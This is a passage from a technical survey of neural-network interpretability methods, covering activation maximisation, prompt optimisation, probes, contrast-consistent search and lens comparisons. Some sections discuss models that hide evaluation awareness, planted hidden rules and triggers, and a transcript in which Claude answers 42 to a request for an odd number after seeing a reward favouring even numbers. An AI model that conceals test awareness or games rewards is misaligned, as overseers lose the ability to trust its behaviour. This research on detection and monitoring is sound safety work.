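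The entry closest to plain activation maximisation found three of the four triggers. Its designers chose weak constraints, reasoning that stronger ones can produce sensible-looking details the network never learned. They also found that maximising the logit mostly brought out the ordinary features of the class and hid the trigger, so a trigger can change the network's answer without appearing in the input that maximises the logit.

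### Misleading images and provable limits

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a visualisation doesn't have to reflect what a unit normally does. They built circuits that made visualisations show arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Bareeva and colleagues later manipulated visualisations without changing the architecture, in both convolutional networks and vision transformers, and proposed a defence. An auditor who receives a network from someone else therefore can't rely on visualisations alone.

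Few networks are deliberately deceptive, so the second part of *Don't trust your eyes* matters more in practice. It tests an ordinary Inception V1. The researchers visualised the output unit for each class, fed the images back into the network and compared the activations at every layer with those for photographs. If s is the rank correlation between two sets of activations, their score is

(s_visualisation − s_different) / (s_same − s_different),

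where s_visualisation compares a visualisation with photographs of its class, s_same compares two photographs of one class, and s_different compares photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that the network processes the visualisation as it would another photograph of the class. A score of 0 means that the resemblance is no greater than between a cat and an aeroplane.

The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, then rose. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They acknowledge that differences in the early layers are less worrying, because a visualisation may use unusual colours or textures and still show the right object. But the score was also low in layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects. The experiment covers only one visualisation method and one kind of unit, so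 other methods would need separate tests.

The third part proves limits on what we can infer from a maximum. Suppose f takes values between 0 and 1, and a perfect visualisation gives the inputs where f is smallest and largest, and its values there. If we predict f(x) for a new x by guessing the midpoint of these two values, the error is at most half the difference between them. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, or even for functions that never decrease when an input coordinate increases. No rule is even guaranteed to tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

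Even linear functions of two variables are a problem. Take

f(x) = (x₁ + 3x₂)/4 and g(x) = (3x₁ + x₂)/4,

with both coordinates between 0 and 1. Each function has its minimum, 0, at (0, 0) and its maximum, 1, at (1, 1), so their visualisations are identical. At (0, 1), however, f is 0.75 and g is 0.25. Guarantees are possible for constant functions and for linear functions of a single variable. If we know that f changes slowly enough, we can also tell which extreme f(x) is closer to.

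These are worst-case results, and visualisations can still be useful. The 82% accuracy in the first human study shows that people can often make good guesses about real units, but those guesses depend on knowledge of images and networks that the maximum itself does not provide. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisation to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside dataset examples.

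### Several images, or more realistic ones

Some researchers respond to the criticism by producing several different images for each unit. Nguyen and colleagues describe a unit that responds to both human and lion faces, and a single image may show only one of them. Starting from different noise often gives similar images, so researchers have to encourage variety. They can group photographs into clusters and start from each cluster's average, penalise similarity between the images, or maximise the unit together with a second one. For example, maximising "bird" together with "apron" and then with "candles" gives two distinct birds. Producing several images reveals more of what a unit responds to, but researchers have to decide how different the images should be, and too strong a penalty could force differences that don't affect the unit's activation.

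*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image until its activations have the same distribution as those of reference photographs, instead of maximising an activation. The references come either from a class or from the image patches that activate a unit most. For each channel of a layer, the method sorts both sets of values and pairs them by rank. If the image has activations (5, 1, 3) and the references have (2, 6, 4), the targets are (6, 2, 4), and the loss is the mean squared difference, which is 1. This discourages repeated patterns, since they would produce too many high values. For inner units, the method also weights activations by their relevance to the unit, so that grass does not appear in the image for a beak detector just because birds often stand on it.

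VITAL's images are much easier to recognise than those from MACO or the Fourier method. When the images were generated from a ResNet-50, a separate model called CLIP identified the intended class in 66.6% of VITAL's, 12.9% of MACO's and 6.7% of the Fourier method's. The figure for real photographs was 69.1%. In a study with 58 people, participants' free descriptions of VITAL's images were also closer to the true class. The ResNet-50 itself assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class, but only 29% of MACO's.

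Much of this improvement may come from the reference photographs. For a class output, they are labelled examples of that class, so the image should be expected to look like it. Matching intermediate activations should also help an image pass the layer-by-layer test of Geirhos and colleagues, but partly because the method optimises for something very similar to what the test measures. Görgün and colleagues avoid generative models because one cannot tell which parts of the image come from the generator. To a lesser extent, it is also unclear which parts of their images come from the reference photographs.

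Zhou and colleagues accept a generative model but change the goal. Instead of the single best image, they draw samples from a density proportional to

p(x)·exp(βf(x)),

where p is the distribution of natural images, as approximated by a diffusion model, and β sets how much the activation counts. Of all distributions with a given average activation, this one is closest to p, as measured by KL divergence. Suppose 90% of images have activation 0 and 10% have activation 2. With β = 1, the second group gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight and makes up 45% of the samples. The samples are then ordinary images in which the feature is more common, not extreme images that would never occur.

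The researchers tested this on 100 features of the image model DINOv3, with all methods tuned to reach similar activations. Four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had produced it. The average was 2.92 for the new method and 1.92 for MACO. The ratings did not include photographs from the dataset, which had been the stronger competitor in earlier studies. Images can also convey a clear concept that is not the one the feature represents. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images can hide unnatural patterns that the model responds to.

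### Searching over text

Gradient ascent doesn't work directly on language models, because text is discrete. A small step from the embedding of one token does not usually lead to the embedding of another. The gradient can still suggest replacements. If w_i is the embedding of the current token and w_j that of a possible substitute, swapping them changes f by approximately

(w_j − w_i)·∇f,

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. *Greedy coordinate gradient*, a method from research on adversarial attacks, uses this estimate only to shortlist replacements, then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best.

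Text optimised only to maximise an activation is usually gibberish. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the text becomes less likely under the model. Their method, *evolutionary prompt optimisation* (EPO), maintains several prompts with different penalty strengths, ranging from fluent text with a modest activation to less fluent text with a high one. It works for neurons, output logits and arbitrary directions.

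*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) measures how well such methods balance activation and fluency. Its 715 tasks include activating 205 SAE features, rewriting a sentence in each of 500 stories to change the next word, and recovering the triggers of ten models with planted behaviours. The researchers also tested two changes to EPO. In one, a language model periodically rewrites EPO's candidates. The other keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and regenerates the text around them. Both gave better combinations of activation and fluency than standard EPO, which the researchers considered not fluent enough for practical safety work.

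Some solutions met the objective in unintended ways. In one task, the story described experts assessing a politician's healthcare plan, and the goal was to make "rash" a more likely verdict than "sound". EPO inserted a nonsensical sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which promotes the medical meaning of "rash". Such shortcuts can help show what a feature detects. If an SAE feature responds strongly to a particular word in any context, it probably detects the word rather than the concept.

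In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) found that the search easily gets stuck, so the outcome depends heavily on the starting prompt. Their method, also called ADAPT, builds several groups of promising prompts from the model's own predictions, then improves them with a mixture of gradient-guided and predicted replacements. It keeps the groups separate so that one early success does not displace the rest, and gradually increases the fluency penalty. On SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, it outperformed EPO and two other methods across layers and types of feature.

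A search takes about 80 seconds per feature on one GPU. For thousands of features, running the model over a large body of text takes less compute, because a single pass covers them all. Optimisation is better for a few directions, or when the available text cannot distinguish between two explanations. For example, if every passage about a topic in the dataset is in French, only new text can show whether a direction responds to the topic or the language.

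Synthetic text may have the same problem as synthetic images. According to *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025), earlier work on two OPT models found that optimised prompts tend to activate different pathways from natural language. One could test this for a given feature with Geirhos and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison, using passages from a dataset instead of photographs.

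## Training probes on labelled examples

Activation maximisation starts with a direction and searches for inputs that activate it. Probing starts with inputs that people have already labelled and searches for a direction that separates the labels. For a yes-or-no property, the usual procedure is:

1. Collect texts with and without the property. Run the network on each and record the activation h at one layer, often at the last token.
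2. Set some texts aside for testing.
3. Fit a weight vector w so that w·h is high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones.
4. Compute the AUROC or accuracy on the test texts.
5. Repeat for other layers, and use a third set of texts to choose among them.

The simplest way to do step 3 is to take the difference between the two class means, Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀. The *Fisher discriminant* also corrects for variation within each class, giving w = Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the within-class covariance. *Logistic regression* models the probability that an example is positive as sigmoid(w·h + b), and chooses the w and b that make the labels most probable.

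Activations in a language model have thousands of coordinates, often more than there are labelled examples. In that case, a linear probe can perfectly separate almost any labels on its training texts, even random labels, so only its test score is informative. Fitting the probe also needs a penalty on large weights. *RAPTOR* (2026) tunes only the strength of this penalty, using validation data.

### The best detector and the best lever

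A probe's weights don't show where the network stores a concept. Suppose a concept raises the first of two coordinates by 1 and doesn't affect the second. Within each class, both coordinates vary normally with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Projecting onto the difference between the class means, (1, 0), gives an AUROC of 0.76. Projecting onto the Fisher discriminant, which is proportional to (1, −0.8), gives 0.88, but it uses the second coordinate only to cancel noise in the first.

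This makes the discriminant a poor direction to intervene on. Removing it leaves part of the concept behind, and a new probe trained on what remains still reaches an AUROC of 0.63. If the mean difference is removed instead, a new probe scores 0.5, which is chance level. A similar difference was found earlier in attention heads, where the best direction for detecting a feature was not the direction that represented it.

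Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the split in three language models. They used the directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

which approach Δμ as λ grows and correct more for the covariance as it shrinks. For each direction, they measured how well it detected truthfulness or sentiment and how strongly adding it changed the model's behaviour. To keep the comparison fair, they set the strength of each push so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences equally. The best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best probe in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Δμ itself was not always the best choice. For sentiment, a direction in between steered 27% to 56% more strongly, although this gain shrank or disappeared when they used matching texts for probing and steering.

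Probe directions can still influence a model's output. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) adds or subtracts probe weights while a model describes an image, and reports cases in which the description changes as expected. These cases don't show how often probe directions have such an effect.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. If "walk" appears many times in the training texts, a part-of-speech probe may learn to associate the word with "verb", regardless of what the network has computed about grammar. Shuffling the labels example by example doesn't reveal this, because memorising shuffled labels doesn't help the probe on the test set.

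Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a better control. They give every word a random tag, keep that tag wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe on the random tags. A probe that memorises words will now do well on the test set too. They define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

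| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and over 21 on the random one, so its extra capacity goes mostly into memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, did not help consistently. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy (96.6%) than its first but higher selectivity (31.4). The first layer may be more accurate simply because word identity is easier to read from it.

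Control tasks have drawn two main objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control, so the control is an unnatural task that rewards pure memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a randomly initialised one, so it also depends on the activations. Selectivity is therefore better for comparing probes on the same activations than for comparing networks. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the activations, and argues that this makes tuning for selectivity unnecessary.

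The untrained copy is a useful control for probes too, because random weights preserve some information about which words are in the text. A probe's score on the trained network is evidence of something the network learned only to the extent that it exceeds the score of a probe trained on the untrained copy.

### Recursive feature machines as probes

Linear probes miss properties that depend nonlinearly on activations, while most nonlinear probes don't return a direction. After fitting a recursive feature machine (RFM), the kernel regression that reweights its inputs by its own AGOP, to labelled activations, one can use its predictions to detect such properties and the top eigenvectors of its AGOP as directions. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) uses an RFM in this way to detect motivated reasoning in language models.

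The gradients here are the probe's, not the language model's. The AGOP of an RFM shows which directions the probe uses to predict the labels, but as with any probe, the language model may not use those directions.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, compared RFMs with linear probes on seven detection tasks. The table gives F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B when each probe uses its best single layer:

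| Task | RFM | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations in question answering | 0.917 | 0.922 | **0.927** |
| Hallucinations in general, with directions from question answering | **0.669** | 0.617 | 0.244 |
| Hallucinations, FAVA dataset | **0.614** | 0.603 | 0.235 |
| Type of query likely to cause hallucinations | **0.674** | 0.651 | 0.658 |
| Harmful requests to agents | **0.814** | 0.783 | 0.564 |
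| Toxic chat | 0.566 | **0.648** | 0.609 |
| Untruthful text | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.872 |

RFMs did best on four tasks, but on two of those their lead over the better linear probe was well within the variation between test splits. On toxic chat, linear regression also beat RFMs in the two other models. Combining directions from all layers often helped as much as changing the type of probe. On the first task, combining them raised the RFM's accuracy from 91.6% to 93.8% and logistic regression's from 92.8% to 93.5%.

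The second row shows why probes need testing on a new domain. Logistic regression was the best probe on question answering but by far the worst when the researchers transferred its directions to general text. Part of the drop may come from a badly placed threshold, which can lower F1 even when the direction is good. Measuring AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would separate that problem from a poor direction.

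The researchers also steered models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, and GPT-4o rated the results. RFM directions worked best, and directions from both kinds of linear regression did better than the mean difference. This seems to conflict with Sadeghi and Becker's results, but they tested different concepts and, unlike these researchers, matched the side effects of the directions they compared. All the methods did about equally well at translation between human languages.

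### Looking for truth without labels

Labels are hardest to get where nobody knows the right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed replacing them with a rule of logic, that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), trains a linear probe as follows:

1. Turn each question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No".
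2. Record the activations. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train p(x) = sigmoid(θ·h + b) to minimise the average over questions of

 [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

4. Answer each question by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻).

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 are consistent but uninformative, and their loss is 0.25.

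Swapping "true" and "false" doesn't change the loss, so the researchers reported whichever assignment was more accurate, which uses a little information from the labels. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

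The argument for CCS was that few features other than truth would satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for every yes-or-no property of the questions, there is a probe with zero loss. The probe outputs p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 if the question has the property, such as an even number of words, and p(x⁺) = 0 and p(x⁻) = 1 if it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe on real activations can express such a property, or that training would find it.

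This happened in their experiments when they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and applied CCS to the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance, and many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting points, identified the added word perfectly. A direction for the word alone would give x⁺ and x⁻ the same probability, which the loss penalises, so these probes must have used some combination of the word and the answer. PCA and a standard clustering method also separated the prompts by the added word.

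A more realistic distraction had the same effect. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS, PCA and clustering all predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may not represent an opinion, but may instead detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the proposed answer. In another experiment, the researchers told the model that Alice always answers wrongly on texts about companies, but did not give her opinion of the text. On these texts, almost half of the CCS probes still predicted her wrong answer.

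CCS and PCA also agreed more often than their accuracies would predict. An earlier analysis found that PCA on the differences between paired activations was about 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. Most of CCS's performance therefore seems to come from building the pairs, with the consistency loss adding little. Like PCA, CCS finds whatever differs most prominently between the pairs. Using gradients of the output would not automatically fix this, because the output of a model that repeats Alice's opinion depends on that opinion. An easy test for any unlabelled method is to add a harmless distraction to the prompts and check whether the direction it finds tracks the distraction.

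### Probes and lenses on the same errors

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) compared probes with lenses on Minerva-7B, a language model trained on Italian and English. The 125 prompts combined 25 facts with five ways of introducing a falsehood, such as asking for the population of "London, capital of France". The model answered 29 of them wrongly. Davide and Collovà then checked whether the truth was still detectable in the model's activations.

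For the two lenses, this meant finding the correct answer among the top ten tokens in at least one of layers 19 to 29. The probe was a logistic regression trained on 640 prompts, with true and false premises, about 64 other facts. Its accuracy was highest at layer 10, at 77%, and only about 61% in layers 19 to 29.

| Method | Errors in which it detected the truth | Difference from the Jacobian lens | False alarms on 20 prompts with true premises |
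|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 25 of 29 | – | Not measured |
| Logit lens | 21 of 29 | p = 0.125 | Not measured |
| Probe at its best layer | 18 of 29 | p = 0.118 | 4 |
| Probe restricted to layers 19–29 | 14 of 29 | p = 0.013 | 5 |

Only the restricted probe did significantly worse than the Jacobian lens. With the restriction, all methods use the same layers, but in practice nobody would choose layers where a probe works badly.

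The methods also had different tasks. The probe had to classify a premise as true or false from the activation alone. The lens needed no labels for training, but the researchers testing it already knew the correct answer and only had to find it at any of 11 layers. The missing false-alarm rate also matters because the lens can show wrong answers too. On a question about the Mona Lisa, it showed the names of competing painters in early layers. Counting how often a plausible wrong answer reaches the top ten would show how much of the 25 reflects knowledge of the right one.

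The researchers also tried to correct the answers in the 25 cases where the Jacobian lens had revealed the correct answer. Two annotators, who didn't know which intervention they were judging, found that removing the lens direction for the false answer corrected 11 answers and made three worse. Removing a random direction corrected none. Removing the logit lens's direction worked about as well as removing the Jacobian lens's. On an automatic check that was more lenient than the annotators, they restored the correct answer in 12 and 13 cases, respectively.

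Removing the probe's direction restored no correct answers and changed only three outputs. Davide and Collovà conclude that a property can be decodable without controlling what the model writes. That is true in general, but their experiment is a weak test of it because they removed the direction in layers 19 to 29, whereas the probe worked best at layer 10. The direction also represents whether the premise is false, not a particular wrong answer, so there is little reason to expect that removing it would restore the right answer. Pushing activations towards "false premise" at layer 10 would test the probe more directly.

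### Detecting unspoken evaluation awareness

Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested without saying so, which leaves researchers with no label to check a detector against. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created a label by training a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, and not to discuss the evaluation in its reasoning. They built ten probes and 22 lens readouts on the original model, which had never learned the symbol's meaning, and used them to predict when § would appear in the trained model's answers.

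The table gives AUROC scores at the position just before the model starts to reason. The first probe is the mean difference between moments when the original model was about to mention a test and moments when it wasn't. The second uses 16 pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The short word list, "fictional" and "simulation", comes from the original work on the Jacobian lens. The long list has dozens of words about testing, and its score subtracts words about deployment.

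| Test set | Probe from reasoning | Probe from prompt pairs | Lens, short list | Lens, long list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.477 | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The lens scored below or above the best probe depending on the choice of words. But the long list was the best of 22 readouts on these same test sets, and the first probe was the best of ten. As a control, the researchers scored 12 neutral directions, choosing layers as they did for the probes. The 95th percentile of the neutral directions' scores at this position was 0.692, above the best probe's median.

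BBH, a set of reasoning problems, should probably not count. Its prompts start with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians are 0.527 for the best probe and 0.657 for the long list. The lens therefore keeps some advantage, but on only three test sets. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that neither method is reliable for this purpose.

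The probe from prompt pairs was useless for detection but gave the best direction for steering. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, adding this direction to the activations raised the share of answers with § from 14.8% to 37.5%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.9%. A poor detection score is therefore not a reason to rule out a direction. The opposite happened in Minerva-7B, where a probe detected something but removing its direction had no useful effect.

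### What labels cost and what they leave out

Training a probe on labelled examples can take little effort when the concept is clear and examples are easy to collect. Beaglehole and colleagues needed as few as 64 labelled prompts for some concepts, and fitting a linear probe takes seconds, whereas fitting a Jacobian lens can take hours on a GPU. A labelled test set can also be used to measure a detector's false-alarm rate, which anyone using the detector as a monitor needs to know.

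When labels are few and the concept is difficult, it can be better to use the labels to choose among candidates than to fit weights. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) looks for the step at which an AI agent made its decisive mistake. Its method uses a small labelled set only to select settings. A logistic probe with 4,096 weights, trained on the same labels, was less accurate on all four test sets with both models, by 3.7 to 21.7 percentage points. Lin's test on grammatical tags likewise used labels only to pick one of 450 directions already obtained from the gradients.

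More labels don't help if they describe the wrong thing. In the evaluation-awareness study, § mostly tracked signs that a question looked like a test item, not suspicions about the user's intentions. At the position in the table, a mean-difference probe trained on remarks about test questions had a median AUROC of 0.642, but one trained on remarks about intentions had only 0.519. Someone with only the second kind of label might have concluded that the activations held no sign of evaluation awareness. The problem is deeper for truth because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, labels record what people know, or think the model knows, and there is no agreed way to establish what the model itself knows.

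A probe also can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to label, such as the face network's use of the eyes to detect lipstick. A probe for lip colour might have scored well and seemed to confirm the obvious explanation, that the network relies on the lips. Once a method that doesn't need labels has found a possible feature, labelling a few hundred examples is often the quickest way to measure how reliably the direction detects it and how often it gives false alarms.

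## Comparing the methods on the same structure

When two methods disagree about a network, they may be answering different questions, or one of them may have failed. It is easiest to tell which on a function small enough to work out by hand. Let

f(x) = θx₂x₃, with θ = 1,

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent normal variables with mean zero and variances 9, 1 and 1. Think of x as the activation at some layer and f as the network's output. The activation contains x₁, which varies most, but the output ignores it.

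### Ten results for one function

The gradient of f with respect to x is (0, x₃, x₂), and most of these results follow from it.

| Method | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Which directions vary most? | x₁ first, then a tie between x₂ and x₃ |
| Average gradient | Which small steps raise f on average? | (0, 0, 0) |
| AGOP | Which small steps change f most, whatever the sign? | diag(0, 1, 1) |
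| Gradient at (0, 2, 1) | Which small steps raise f at this input? | (0, 1, 2) |
| Activation maximisation on the unit ball | Where is f largest? | ±(0, 1, 1)/√2, where f = ½ |
| Derivative at the origin | Which small steps from zero change f? | None |
| Push of size R from the origin | Which large steps from zero change f? | (0, 1, 1)/√2 and (0, 1, −1)/√2, by R²/2 |
| eNTK | Which inputs depend on θ in the same way? | One eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue, which lists the values of f |
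| Linear probe for x₁ | Can we read x₁ from the activation? | Yes, perfectly |
| Linear regression of f on x | Can we predict f from a weighted sum of coordinates? | No, it explains none of the variance |

The average gradient is zero because x₂ and x₃ both average zero. In the AGOP, x₂² and x₃² both average 1, and x₂x₃ averages zero.

These results are all correct, though some seem to contradict each other. PCA and the probe show that x₁ is present and varies a lot, while the AGOP shows that f doesn't use it. At (0, 2, 1), a small step in x₃ has twice the effect of one in x₂, because f multiplies x₃ by x₂. Over the whole dataset, x₂ and x₃ matter equally.

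The zeros from the average gradient, the regression and the derivative at the origin are more misleading, because they suggest that f doesn't depend on x when x₂ and x₃ determine it exactly. For normally distributed inputs, Stein's lemma implies that the average gradient and the regression fail together. A Jacobian lens would fail here too. Activation maximisation finds a true maximum at (0, 1, 1)/√2, but x₂ + x₃ is also largest at that point on the unit ball, so the result can't show that f is a product.

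The AGOP finds the right plane but no preferred axes within it, and it is debatable whether this is a failure. If p = (x₂ + x₃)/√2 and q = (x₂ − x₃)/√2, then

x₂x₃ = ½(p² − q²).

A network could compute f by multiplying x₂ by x₃, or by squaring p and q and subtracting, much as Lin's network with squared hidden units forms its products. The outputs are identical, so we can't tell from f alone which pair the network uses. We would have to look at the units between x and f. The large pushes pick out p and q because of the shape of f, whichever way the network computes it. Clustering the individual gradients separated the features in the example with two ReLUs, but it doesn't help here because the gradients point in all directions of the plane equally often.

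The results also depend on the dataset. If x₃ has mean 2 instead of 0, the average gradient becomes (0, 2, 0) and the AGOP becomes diag(0, 5, 1). Both now rank x₂ first, although f has not changed.

The eNTK depends on how the network stores the function. Suppose the network computes (a·x)(b·x), with weights a = (0, 1, 0) and b = (0, 0, 1). The outputs don't change, but the kernel is now

K(x, x′) = (x₂x₂′ + x₃x₃′)(x·x′).

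On a large dataset, the kernel's top two eigenvectors are combinations of x₁x₂ and x₁x₃, with eigenvalues of about 9 per input, compared with 2 for the eigenvector whose entries are the values of f. The network doesn't use x₁, but x₁ dominates because a small change to its weight, which is currently zero, would have a large effect on the output. The kernel therefore also detects features that the network could easily start to use.

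### Three readouts for an auditing agent

For large models, nobody knows the right answer in this way, so published comparisons need a substitute. One option is to give different tools to the same *auditing agent*, a language model that investigates another model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the agent received six transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6 and judged 18 claims about what the model was representing at the time. The agent had one tool, which it could query at any token. The tool returned either SAE features, the Jacobian lens's top 25 tokens at layer 71, or the output of a *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA), which describes an activation in written text. Another language model scored each answer out of ten, half for correctness and half for the evidence cited. The researchers averaged the scores over ten runs.

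The lens modestly outperformed SAEs overall. It did about as well as the NLA, or slightly better, on four of the six transcripts. In one of these, Claude declined to blackmail an executive, and the claim was that it recognised the scenario as a test. In another, it wrote a couplet ending in "rabbit", and the claims concerned planning the rhyme. In a third, a rigged calculator returned 492 and Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without comment. In the fourth, it repeatedly worked out that the answer to a geometry problem was 24 but kept writing 48.

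The lens did clearly worse on the other two transcripts. In one, Claude saw a reward function that rewarded even numbers, and when the user asked for a random odd number, Claude answered 42. The lens scored 4.5 here and the NLA 10.0. One claim concerned whether Claude registered that it had achieved a hidden goal and suspected it was being evaluated. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent considered suggestive but inconclusive. A list of words may be too vague to establish such a specific claim.

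In the other, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and Claude replied in Russian. The lens scored 6.0 and the NLA 9.9. One claim was that Claude represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka". The lens showed no Russian-specific tokens that early, so the agent rejected the claim and lost points.

It may have been right to reject it. The reference answers came from an earlier study that relied on NLAs, which the researchers acknowledge may be unreliable. If the NLA was wrong about the early tokens, a method that correctly found nothing there would still lose points. The NLA's near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of its accuracy. Because the test favours the NLA, the four transcripts on which the lens performed about as well are stronger evidence than the two on which it did worse. The lens was also limited to one layer, to match the earlier study. The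 comparison has no condition in which the agent works from the transcript alone, so it can't show how much any of the tools helped.

The same work compares the lens with the NLA as a detector of evaluation awareness. The NLA flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions where Claude was about to respond. A lens score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation" separated these from 594 other positions with an AUROC of 0.853. The score also fell on all 11 sets of test prompts, significantly on eight, when the researchers rewrote the prompts to look like real use. But in the tests by Donnelly and colleagues, the same two words did little better than chance at predicting when the trained model would signal evaluation awareness. The models differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but two readouts can agree with each other and still both fail to predict behaviour. The positions flagged by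 the NLA are also rare, so a monitor with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary positions would produce about 4,700 false alarms across the 94,000 positions, compared with at most 198 correct ones.

Donnelly and colleagues also tested *activation oracles*, copies of a model that were trained to answer questions about an activation inserted into them. The best oracle readout had a median AUROC of 0.632, compared with 0.580 for the best readout from the same model without the extra training, so the training added little.

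### Planted rules

Planting a known rule in a model provides a reference answer that doesn't depend on any of the tools. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, and each copy learned its own hidden rule for answering yes or no. One set of rules concerned whether to buy a car, given ten fields such as its colour and horsepower. Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of these fields. An agent saw ten inputs with the model's answers, plus one tool's output for the same inputs, and then predicted the model's answers to 90 others.

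The table covers the 240 models that were not trained to explain themselves. *Relevance patching* modifies the backward pass much as the R-lens does. *Circuit tracing* estimates how features in successive layers influence one another.

| Added to the ten examples | Accuracy on new inputs | F1 for naming the right fields |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.4% |
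| Gradient of the answer by input | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| The model's answer to "because…" | 76.4% | 65.7% |
| SAE features chosen by gradient | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% |

Only the two gradient methods helped consistently. Their lead is much clearer for naming the fields than for accuracy, because accurate predictions also require the right thresholds. Relevance patching's accuracy lead over using no tool grew to about ten points when there were three examples instead of ten.

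Zhong and colleagues then examined what determined each tool's score for a field. Whether the field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variance in scores for relevance patching, 19% for the plain gradient and 2% for the logit lens. Which field it was, regardless of the rule, explained 47% for the logit lens and about 3% for relevance patching. The logit lens mostly reflected what the text was about, while the gradients mostly reflected what the decision depended on. This is the same difference as between x₁ and x₂ in the worked example.

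This result supports gradients on an easier task than discovering features. The fields already have names and fixed places in the text, so a method only has to rank them. The SAEs may also have been at a disadvantage, because they were trained on the original Gemma model, which had never learned the rules. A simple program, built with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, took a vote among trees that fit the ten examples. It reached 77.1%, nearly as high as the gradient method, without any access to the network.

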